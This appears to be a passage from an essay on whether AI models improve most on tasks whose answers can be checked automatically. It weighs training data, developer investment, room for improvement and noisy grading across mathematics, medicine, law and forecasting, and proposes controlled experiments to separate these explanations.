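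Mathematics has far more practice problems than most areas of law. If the amount of training data matters, gains should rise with the number of examples even when the method of checking answers stays the same. Criminal records are a good way to test this, because a program checks common and rare charges in the same way. A researcher could train one copy of a model on 5,000 cases of a common charge and another on 200, then swap the quantities for a second charge. The medical evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues got most of their 8-billion-parameter model's MedQA gain from 1,200 questions, but more data helped a little.

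Toner's point that coding is lucrative suggests that gains may depend on how much developers invest in a task. If so, performance on a checkable task that nobody has worked on should improve little. GeoBench fits that prediction. Models guess where a photo was taken, and a program can measure the error in kilometres, yet Epoch AI found almost no benefit from reasoning models. Weak image understanding could also explain this result.

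*SyntaxBench* (2026) reports a similar result without images. It tests simple operations on the characters in a text, which a program can check exactly. Qwen3.6-27B sometimes did worse with thinking on. Gemma4-31B did about the same with thinking on or off on four of the tasks, but those tasks were nearly saturated, so there was little to gain.

In medicine, developers often test on the US licensing exam and presumably much less on the Polish pharmacists' exam. Comparing gains on equally difficult questions from both would show whether developers' attention matters when answers are checked the same way. If it does, training the same starting model equally on both exams should shrink the difference in gains.

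A test can be too easy or too hard to show a gain. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, thinking made almost no difference on the easiest mathematics problems and added about 15 points on GSM8K. On difficult date calculations, thinking raised accuracy to roughly 50% at most, although those answers are as easy to check as the mathematics answers.

In medicine too, the model with the lower starting score gained more. Thinking raised GLM-5.2's MedXpertQA score by 21.4 points from 30.0%, but Claude Opus 5's by only 1.8 points from 60.5%. GLM's greater room for improvement can't fully explain the difference, because thinking removed 31% of GLM's errors and only 5% of Claude's. Claude may already do more of the necessary reasoning with thinking off.

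It is harder to say how much room for improvement forecasting has. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), the best agent, GPT 5.5, correctly predicted 25% of the outcomes on open-ended questions, but nobody knows what share was predictable from the news available at the time.

A researcher could use court records to separate the effect of checkable answers from the effect of how much room the starting model has to improve. The researcher could select questions about statutes and questions about which range a prison term falls in, so that the starting model gets both kinds right equally often. A smaller gain on the prison-term questions would then be harder to attribute to the starting score.

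Models may have improved as much at consultations and essays as at tasks with checkable answers, but noisy grading could hide the gains. If a grader reverses 20% of right-or-wrong marks at random, a real gain of 10 points appears as 6. Pass marks can also hide progress. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that improves from three to eight still fails.

A researcher could measure how much of the gain noisy grading hides by having two judges grade the same written diagnoses, one with the confirmed answer and one without. If the judge without the answer finds a much smaller gain, noisy grading explains part of the difference between exams and consultations.

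### The AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics shows how far models have advanced where checking is most reliable. In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1's 74% on a high-school competition as a major advance. On October 26, 2026, it released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) adds that earlier human work behind the proof did not receive proper credit, an omission that a proof checker can't detect.

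A comparable breakthrough in legal argument would be harder to recognise, so the contrast between mathematics and law partly reflects how visible progress is in each. The other explanations also predict rapid progress in mathematics, because it has many practice problems, heavy investment and plenty of harder problems left to solve, and because a proof depends less on obscure facts than a diagnosis does.

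The models have also improved in general. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model that leads in mathematics therefore usually does well elsewhere. Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, but the correlation still makes it risky to attribute a model's success in mathematics to the reward it received there.

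Checkable answers can also help without any reinforcement learning. A model that rarely finds a valid proof can make thousands of attempts, and a proof checker can pick out one that works. If a model suggested thousands of diagnoses and there were no reliable way to check them, nobody would know which to trust. A model's success in finding a famous proof may therefore come as much from checking many attempts as from training on checked answers.

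To isolate the effect of training, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same theorems, using a proof checker to reward one and a judge model's scores to reward the other. Each copy would then get one attempt at each new theorem, so that the checker could not be used to select among attempts.
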